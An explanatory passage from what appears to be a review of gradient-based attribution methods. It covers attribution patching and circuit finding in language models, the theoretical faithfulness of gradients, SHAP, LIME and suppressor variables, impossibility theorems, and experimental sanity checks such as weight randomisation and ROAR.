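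In a translation, many next words may be acceptable, so explaining only one would be arbitrary. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain the whole probability distribution. They start from the divergence between the original distribution and the one after a small change to the input. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every input word. They therefore use its second derivatives to find the direction in which changing the model's final internal vector changes the distribution most, then differentiate the vector's component in that direction with respect to the input. This still takes only one backward pass.

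They tested the scores by zeroing the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and measuring how much the correct token's log-probability fell. For Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the average fall was 1.32 with their method, 1.28 with gradient times input, 1.19 with Integrated Gradients and 0.26 with randomly selected tokens. Their methods significantly beat the best alternative in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but most of the margins were small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random selection.

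### From words to internal parts

Word scores do not show how a model computes its answer. Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each component's output is a vector or number called an activation.

Activation patching tests a component of a language model by changing its activation. For example, a model should continue the prompt "Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In a contrasting prompt, Anna gives the book and the answer is "Tom". Predicting who receives the book is called indirect object identification, and it is a standard test in the field. The researcher runs the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures the change in the output.

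Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂M/∂a.

Here a(x) and a(x′) are the component's activations on the original and contrasting prompts, M is the output measure, and the derivative is taken at a(x). The logistic example used the same first-order approximation to estimate the effect of raising two features at once. Two forward passes give the activations of all components, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives.

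### Where the estimate fails

Attention heads weight tokens with a softmax, which saturates. Suppose that a token's attention weight is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), that s is 8 on the original prompt, and that patching would lower s to −2. The weight would fall by 0.880, from nearly 1 to 0.12. But the slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.003. Kramár and colleagues correct this error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

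They also found that the gradient estimate can be far too small when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 11%, the estimate is 0.001, a hundred times too small. Because blocking the gradient through a layer that carries the indirect effect prevents this cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

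*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a more general fix for flat regions, which is to use Integrated Gradients between the two inputs.

A zero gradient can also be correct but misleading. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, consider a head that attends equally to two tokens carrying the same information. Lowering either attention score shifts weight to the other token and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero for each score, as is the effect of patching either one alone. Changing both scores would change the output, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass to approximate this joint effect. They concede that this naively assumes all the interacting scores change together.

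### Relevance propagation for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a coefficient from these rules.

One rule applies to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the S-shaped cumulative normal curve. The rule treats Φ(z) as a constant and uses it as the coefficient in place of GELU's slope. At z = −1, GELU's output is −0.159, its slope is −0.083, and the rule's coefficient is 0.159. If patching raises z to 0, the output rises by 0.159, which the coefficient predicts exactly, while the slope predicts a fall of 0.083. If patching raises z to 1, the output rises by 1.0. The coefficient predicts a rise of only 0.32, but the slope still predicts a fall.

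Another rule halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Without this rule, gradient times input would count their joint effect twice, as it did for the product x₁x₂. A different rule treats the factor by which the network rescales its activations as a constant.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the effects measured by actual patching, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the measured effects for three of the models, with attribution patching first. The residual stream is the running total of all the components' outputs.

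| Part of the model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| Attention outputs | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| MLP outputs | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.47, 0.62 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates correlated closely with the true values, while the plain gradient's barely did. On the largest model, even RelP's correlations were only between 0.55 and 0.62. A high correlation also doesn't show that estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all half the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

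The same rules improve word scores. Edin and colleagues compared methods on seven models and six datasets by removing the top-ranked words and measuring the damage to the prediction. For Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gradient times input scored 0.18, Integrated Gradients 0.20, relevance propagation 0.66 and GIM 0.69. Liu and colleagues found much smaller gaps, but they did not test relevance propagation.

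### Measuring and correcting the error

The gradient estimate omits curvature, so one can add the Hessian term that Baehrens and colleagues proposed for cases where the gradient is zero. For a change δ in the activation, the corrected estimate is

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the extra term without building the whole Hessian. For large changes, they divide δ into steps and apply the formula at each step. The true change in the softmax example was −0.880; one corrected step gives −0.020, and five give −0.950.

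They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
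| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Errors of this size can change conclusions. One GPT-2 attention head known to take part in the indirect-object task ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction moved the head up to 12th. On the factual task, even five steps removed almost none of the error, and on Pythia a single step more than doubled it.

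The correction also requires separate backward passes for each head, which loses much of the original saving in computation. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest applying it only where the second-order term is large relative to the first. On GPT-2, this selective correction achieved 97% of the full correction's improvement with 28% of the computation.

A few real interventions can also correct the other estimates if the errors tend to have the same sign. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each tested MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B. They used some of these measurements to find the typical error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. The average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The remaining errors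 added up to about 1% of the total effect. Corrections based on errors from earlier prompts were less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Finding circuits

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers use gradient estimates to rank components and connections, keep the top ones, and test the circuit by disabling or replacing the rest. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to remove were best at locating circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a model to produce the attribution scores, later ranked first on the MIB leaderboard.

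On one of the benchmark's measures, which scores circuits by how well they do the task, GIM averaged 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task. Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients averaged 1.56, plain attribution patching 0.93 and random choice 0.27. A score above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, which is possible because they leave out components that make the right answer less likely. On the other measure, which scores circuits by how closely they match the full model's behavior, GIM did about as well as attribution patching with Integrated Gradients.

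GIM also beat exact patching of single connections in two of the three cases where Edin and colleagues report both. But Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching at predicting the effects of single components on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because components that compensate for one another have small effects alone and a large effect together, so a method that is good at finding circuits can still be bad at predicting the effects of individual interventions.

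In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked the neurons with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences, then set all but the top ones to their average activations on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. RelP usually found better circuits than their version of Integrated Gradients, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten.

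They also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons RelP picked out, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Selecting by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is, but they then tested each group's role by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. Doing this changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

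Circuits found by patching can depend on the choice of contrasting prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid contrasting prompts by differentiating the model's loss with respect to its weights. They average the gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, find the main directions that the averages share, and rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from attribution patching. The top ten attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had identified. The method finds circuits without contrasting prompts, but the researchers still used such prompts to test the rankings.

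## In what sense is a gradient a faithful explanation?

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with how the model behaves, but it can match one aspect of that behaviour and miss another. Researchers often measure faithfulness by how well a simple surrogate predicts the model's outputs near the input being explained. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, object that a surrogate can predict well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a credit model gives low scores to everyone in an ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. A surrogate that uses only income may reproduce those scores closely and hide the model's use of ethnicity. Potyka et al. therefore define faithfulness by how the output changes when a feature changes. Their theory covers differentiable classifiers with continuous features, such as blood pressure.

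### The sign and size of a score

Qualitative faithfulness, their weaker requirement, concerns only the sign of a feature's score. If the score is positive, then within some distance of the case, raising the feature must raise the class probability and lowering the feature must lower it. If the score is negative, the reverse must hold.

The distance has to depend on the case. For example, an anomaly detector might output the probability 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), which grows as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so no single sign correctly describes the effect of raising x over the whole range.

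Gradient scoring meets this requirement for every differentiable classifier. Potyka and colleagues also prove that no method that meets it can give a feature a score with the opposite sign to its partial derivative. They conclude that all such methods are qualitatively equivalent to the gradient. This is slightly more than they prove, because the requirement puts no condition on scores of zero, so a method that scored every feature zero would also meet it.

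Quantitative faithfulness concerns size. The scores s must predict the effect of a small change h in the features:

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

Here C is the class probability, h·s is the sum of each feature's change times its score, and e(h) is the error. The error must shrink faster than the step, not just approach zero, because for a tiny step the actual and predicted changes are both tiny whatever the scores are.

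Only the gradient satisfies this. Suppose that the gradient gives feature i the score gᵢ, another method gives it sᵢ, and both methods are quantitatively faithful. Change feature i alone, by an amount t. Both methods' predictions plus their errors equal the same actual output, so

C(x) + t·gᵢ + e_g = C(x) + t·sᵢ + e_s, and therefore gᵢ − sᵢ = (e_s − e_g)/t.

The right-hand side approaches zero as t shrinks. The left-hand side does not depend on t, so it must be zero, and the two scores are equal.

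In the logistic example at (1, 1), the gradient's score for x₁ is 0.393. Its error per unit of step is 0.019 for a step of 0.1 and 0.002 for a step of 0.01. If we use the removal score of 0.462 as a rate in the same way, the error per unit is 0.087 for the first step and 0.071 for the second, and it approaches 0.069 as the step shrinks.

The proof is short because the requirement is the textbook definition of the derivative, with scores in place of the gradient. If faithfulness means predicting the effects of very small changes, the proof settles which method to use, but it gives no reason to prefer that meaning. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that one could quantify a feature's impact in other ways. The definition also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for steps of any particular size. For example, at x = 2, on the flat part of the ramp, a score of 0 is quantitatively faithful, although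 lowering x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Potyka and colleagues also reply to the complaint that gradients are noisy. They argue that scores should change abruptly if the model does, which is right if the aim is to describe the model. They attribute the noise to discrete data such as words and integer pixel values. This explanation is less convincing for images, where Smilkov and colleagues observed derivatives fluctuating under changes too small to see.

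### Does SHAP fail the test?

Potyka and colleagues compared gradient scoring with three other methods. LIME and SILO both fit a linear model around the case and use its coefficients as scores. SILO uses a random forest to decide which training points count as neighbours. SHAP estimates Shapley scores, letting absent features vary as they do in the data.

They applied all four to logistic regression, where the weights show each feature's true direction and rank. For each test case, they computed the rank correlation between the weights and the scores, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average correlations.

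| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Forged banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

The gradient was certain to get 1.000, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights multiplied by p(1 − p). SILO sometimes got even the sign wrong. For one tumour, it gave a score of −0.58 to a feature with a weight of 2.26. On small neural networks, where the true ranking is unknown, LIME's correlation with the gradient was 0.84 to 0.94, and SHAP's was 0.26 to 0.30.

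They concluded that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all, but SHAP measures something else. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives this for features with a mean of zero.

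For f = 2x₁ − x₂ with feature means (1, 0), the average output is 2 and the output at the input (1, 1) is 1, so the SHAP values sum to −1. Since x₁ is at its mean, learning its value does not change the expected output, and it scores 0. The value of x₂ is 1 above its mean, which lowers the output by 1, so it scores −1. The gradient is (2, −1). Both scores for x₁ are correct, because x₁ does not explain why this output is below average, but raising it would raise the output.

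Exact SHAP scores would also do badly in this comparison. If the model is linear and the data are symmetric around their means, every case has an equally likely counterpart with all the distances from the mean reversed. The counterpart's SHAP scores have the opposite signs, so their correlation with the model's weights does too, and the average correlation over all cases is zero. The reported averages are not far from zero.

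The experiment shows that SHAP scores can mislead people who read them as advice on what to change. For the first diabetes patient in the test set, body mass index had the second-largest weight, 2.86, but a SHAP score of −0.006. That score is plausible for someone whose body mass index is close to average, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that a higher body mass index would lower the predicted risk.

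### LIME and the smoothed gradient

LIME explains a prediction f(x) by creating random variations a of the case, running the model on each, and fitting a simple model g to the results. As Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, describe it, g minimises

(1/n) Σ π(x, a) [f(a) − g(a)]² + Ω(g).

The factor π weights each variation according to its distance from x. Ω penalises complicated models, such as linear ones with many non-zero coefficients. If g is linear, its coefficients are the scores. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works where there is no derivative.

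Agarwal and colleagues studied a simplified version, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the case, counts all variations equally, always fits a linear model and has no penalty. They proved that, with unlimited samples, C-LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad with the same noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature, both give feature i the score

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ².

If a regression line is fitted to a model's outputs at points sampled from a normal distribution around an input, its slope approaches the model's average gradient over that distribution as the number of samples grows. This follows from Stein's lemma. For f(x) = x³, with points sampled around x = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, both equal 3.75 in the limit, while the gradient at x = 1 is 3.

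C-LIME and SmoothGrad are quantitatively faithful to a smoothed version of the model, and to the original only where smoothing leaves the gradient unchanged, as in a linear model. But they are more stable. Agarwal and colleagues show that the scores of two cases can differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the cases, where M is the greatest length of the model's gradient and σ is the noise level. Doubling the noise halves this limit but moves the scores further from the gradient. In their experiments, SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than C-LIME to converge.

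The theorem does not cover LIME as people usually run it. By default, the software divides each continuous feature into ranges, so a coefficient reflects whether a value stays in its range, not a rate of change. The high correlations found by Potyka and colleagues suggest that the rankings often agree anyway.

### Which output to differentiate

The gradient is faithful only to the function one differentiates. Potyka and colleagues differentiate the class probability, but explanations of neural networks often differentiate the class scores before the softmax, and the two can give very different results.

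Suppose a network has two classes with scores S_A = 2x₁ and S_B = x₂. The softmax gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(2x₁ − x₂))), so this is the logistic classifier in another form. The gradient of S_A is (2, 0), so its x₂ component is zero even though the probability depends on x₂. Adding 5x₂ to both scores changes this gradient to (2, 5). The probabilities stay the same, because the softmax divides each score's exponential by the sum of both exponentials, and the common factor exp(5x₂) cancels.

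Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function this way, so two networks can make identical predictions and have completely different score gradients. Yet maps of score gradients often pick out the object in a photograph. They propose that this happens because training also teaches a network, as a side effect, what images of each class look like, and the score gradient points towards more typical images of the class. When they trained networks to strengthen this implicit model, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and weakening it had the opposite effect. A sensible map may therefore show what the network has learned about the appearance of dogs without showing how it tells dogs from cats.

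Differentiating the probability removes the ambiguity. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a formula equivalent to

∇p_c = p_c (∇S_c − Σₖ pₖ∇Sₖ).

The sum is the average score gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracting it cancels whatever the classes share. At (1, 1), both versions of the network give (0.393, −0.197). *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, the map for a class probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's score map and those of the other classes. Taking these differences can remove regions that belong to another class.

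The probability gradient still shrinks at confident predictions, as it did at (3, 1), because the weighted average approaches ∇S_c as p_c approaches 1. Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities in general, but they recommend scores for methods affected by vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient is the same expression without the factor p_c, so it does not vanish when the class is very unlikely, but it still vanishes when the class is nearly certain. For any one case, the logarithm only rescales the gradient, so the ranking of features stays the same. This fits their finding that switching to logarithms barely changed the Grad-CAM maps but did change the maps from a method that combines gradients from many points, each with its own p_c.

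The gradient of the log-odds avoids both problems, and in the logistic example it stayed at (2, −1). With several classes, it is ∇S_c minus the average of the other classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. But this gradient does not show that a confident prediction is hard to change, so a user who wants to know how much the probability changes still needs the probability gradient.

### Features that only cancel noise

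Even an exact account of a model's response can mislead people about what the features mean. Wilming and colleagues consider a signal z, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and two measurements, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise. A classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z, so the best model subtracts x₂ from x₁. Its gradient is (1, −1), which gives both features scores of the same size.

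A feature such as x₂, which improves predictions only in combination with another feature, is a suppressor variable. It can get a larger score than the informative feature, x₁. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 and is three times as large in x₁, the weight of x₂ in the best linear model is 2.4 times that of x₁.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model then needs age to judge whether a reading is unusual, and a doctor who sees a large score for age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or may be removing a sex-related distortion from another feature.

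Under one proposed condition, a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with what the model predicts. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP all violate this condition.

The reply is that a gradient explains the model, not the world. Baehrens and colleagues wanted their estimated vectors to help people understand the trained classifier, not the ideal one. Raising x₂ while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output of x₁ − x₂. A score of zero for x₂ would hide this, and a developer who removed x₂ because of that score would spoil a perfect classifier.

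Haufe and colleagues answer that people usually want explanations in order to correct models, make discoveries or choose interventions, and that the model's function alone is not enough for any of these. They note that a real increase in the noise would not change the output, because it would raise x₁ and x₂ together. The gradient gives the same result if we use it for a joint change, since raising both features by 1 changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0. But the gradient does not show that the features move together, which we have to learn from the data or from knowledge of the causes.

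Some methods use the data directly. The Pattern approach, which Haufe and colleagues introduced for linear models, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example this gives (1, 0), because only x₁ varies with z. This correctly locates the signal but does not show how the model would respond to a change in x₂.

A method that takes correlations into account can still give the suppressor a nonzero score. One version of SHAP, for example, uses the known features to predict the missing ones. Suppose the true class is 1 and x₁ alone makes it 75% likely, so the expected output is 0.5. Adding the suppressor, x₂, then raises the output to 1. The suppressor contributes 0 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.25, and x₁ scores 0.75. This divides credit for the prediction reasonably, but it too violates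 the condition that Haufe and colleagues propose.

Nobody knows how much of this happens in practice. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* notes that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

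### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The objection from suppressor variables concerns inferences about the world. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether scores support inferences about the model itself, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all near the case being explained.

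They prove that the answer can be no for any method that is both complete and linear. Complete means the same as for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline can also be a whole dataset, in which case the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over that dataset. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

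A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

- f(x) = x/2, and
- f(x) = min(2x, 1.5 − x).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 0.5. But at the input, x/2 has a slope of 0.5 and the other function has a slope of −1. No rule that uses only the score can distinguish the rising function from the falling one.

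Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour if the baseline lies partly outside the region of interest and the class of models includes enough piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks meet the second condition. Their main result is that, in the worst case over such models, a test based on the score detects the behaviour no more often than it raises a false alarm, which is no better than guessing.

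The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Two further results suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived models. For the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score provably has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models under certain baselines. In experiments on networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images, one feature at a time was moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests.

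The theorem does not apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because none of them is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient can perfectly distinguish features that matter from those that do not, if the changes are small enough. How small they must be depends on the model's curvature. The function 100x² has zero slope at x = 0, as a constant does, but it rises by 1 within a distance of 0.1. In the experiments, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On images, they were about as bad as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so a method to which the theorem does not apply can still be unreliable for changes of the size a user cares about.

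Completeness is useful for dividing up the change in a model's output from a baseline, but it is a mistake to use the resulting scores to predict what a further change to the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers made this mistake by treating eligibility criteria with Shapley scores near zero as having no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment.

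Their alternative is to state the question precisely and query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some distance, one can run the model at many random points within that distance. This is certain to work eventually if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features together, they calculate that detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% reliability could take about 20,000 runs.

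*Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead sorts methods by the choices behind their scores, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with and which path to follow. Reporting those choices helps a reader understand what a score measures, although the theorem still applies.

Another impossibility result concerns collinear features, where one is nearly a linear function of others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Complete here means that the ranking leaves no features tied, and does not refer to the sum of the scores. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ make the same predictions, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each gradient is faithful to its own model. Retraining could therefore reverse the ranking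 with no loss of accuracy, and a ranking that stayed the same would either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied.

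## Do gradient explanations pass experimental tests?

Researchers test explanations of real networks in five main ways. They check whether an explanation changes when the model changes, whether highly scored features matter to the model's accuracy, whether the scores match a known answer, whether the scores stay similar when the input changes slightly, and whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the model. No gradient method does well on all five tests, and some properties that improve a method's result on one test worsen it on another.

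### Randomising the weights

If replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test explanations in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They re-initialised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on those labels, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

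The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM barely changed, no matter how many layers lost their trained weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 10. With the gradient (2, −1, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, 10). If randomising the weights changes the gradient to (−1, 3, −1, −0.5), the scores become (0, 0, −1, −5). The two maps rank the pixels in the same order if the signs are ignored, but in opposite orders if they are kept. In the experiments, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were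 random, but the bird in a photograph stayed visible in the maps, so a viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, and even a network with random weights may respond to it. A correct map of either network would then highlight the digit, so similar maps don't necessarily mean the method is faulty. They designed tasks with a known correct map that a random network would be unlikely to produce. In one, they put a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, next to a photograph from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the first. In their example maps, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but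 both photographs for the random one. Guided backpropagation thus passed a version of the test it had failed before. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

The measure of similarity matters too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, is lowest for uncorrelated maps. A method that output fresh random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result, and the plain gradient benefits because its maps are noisy. Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the early layers, it cannot affect the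 layers above them, so its score should be near zero both before and after randomisation. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does badly on the test, but this argument holds for any method that gives such pixels a score of zero.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test on 565 images, leaving out SSIM because of this criticism. The table gives the rank correlation, ignoring signs, between a trained network's maps and the same network's maps after re-initialising all its convolutional and linear layers. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

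| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |

The 2018 result for the plain gradient and Grad-CAM therefore still holds. Integrated Gradients and LRP keep some of their structure, but ignoring the signs puts Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage, as it did in 2018.

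SmoothGrad's result depends on which layers' weights are randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images. When only the final classifier was randomised, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too.

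Different similarity measures can still lead to different conclusions about the same maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps that its own method, SplitLRP, produced before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00, which is a clear failure, but SSIM was only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, while the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps fell to 0.109, almost exactly the level expected by chance. A cosine close to 1 is weak evidence that two smooth maps with no negative scores are alike, because any two such maps point in roughly the same direction.

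### Removing the features with the highest scores

If an explanation picks out the features a model relies on, removing them should weaken the prediction. In a deletion test, researchers replace pixels from highest score to lowest and measure how fast the class probability falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order.

However, removing pixels creates images unlike any the network saw in training. Thousands of scattered black dots may lower the probability because they make a photograph look strange, even if they cover nothing important. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in their review of gradient methods, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that it is hard to tell this effect apart from the effect of losing important pixels.

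*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion is also highly sensitive to the value that replaces removed pixels. For example, if that value is black, removing a black ball changes nothing, so the test agrees with Integrated Gradients from a black baseline, which gives the ball a score of zero. A test that replaces pixels with white would penalise that score.

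Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the unusual inputs by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. For many popular methods, removing the highest-scored pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

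This result is less damning than it looks, because the new network can learn from information that the old one ignored. If two features are copies of each other and the original network uses only one, removing that one does not make the new network less accurate, since it can use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not drop until every redundant copy was removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the labels remains in the data, which is only indirect evidence about the original model.

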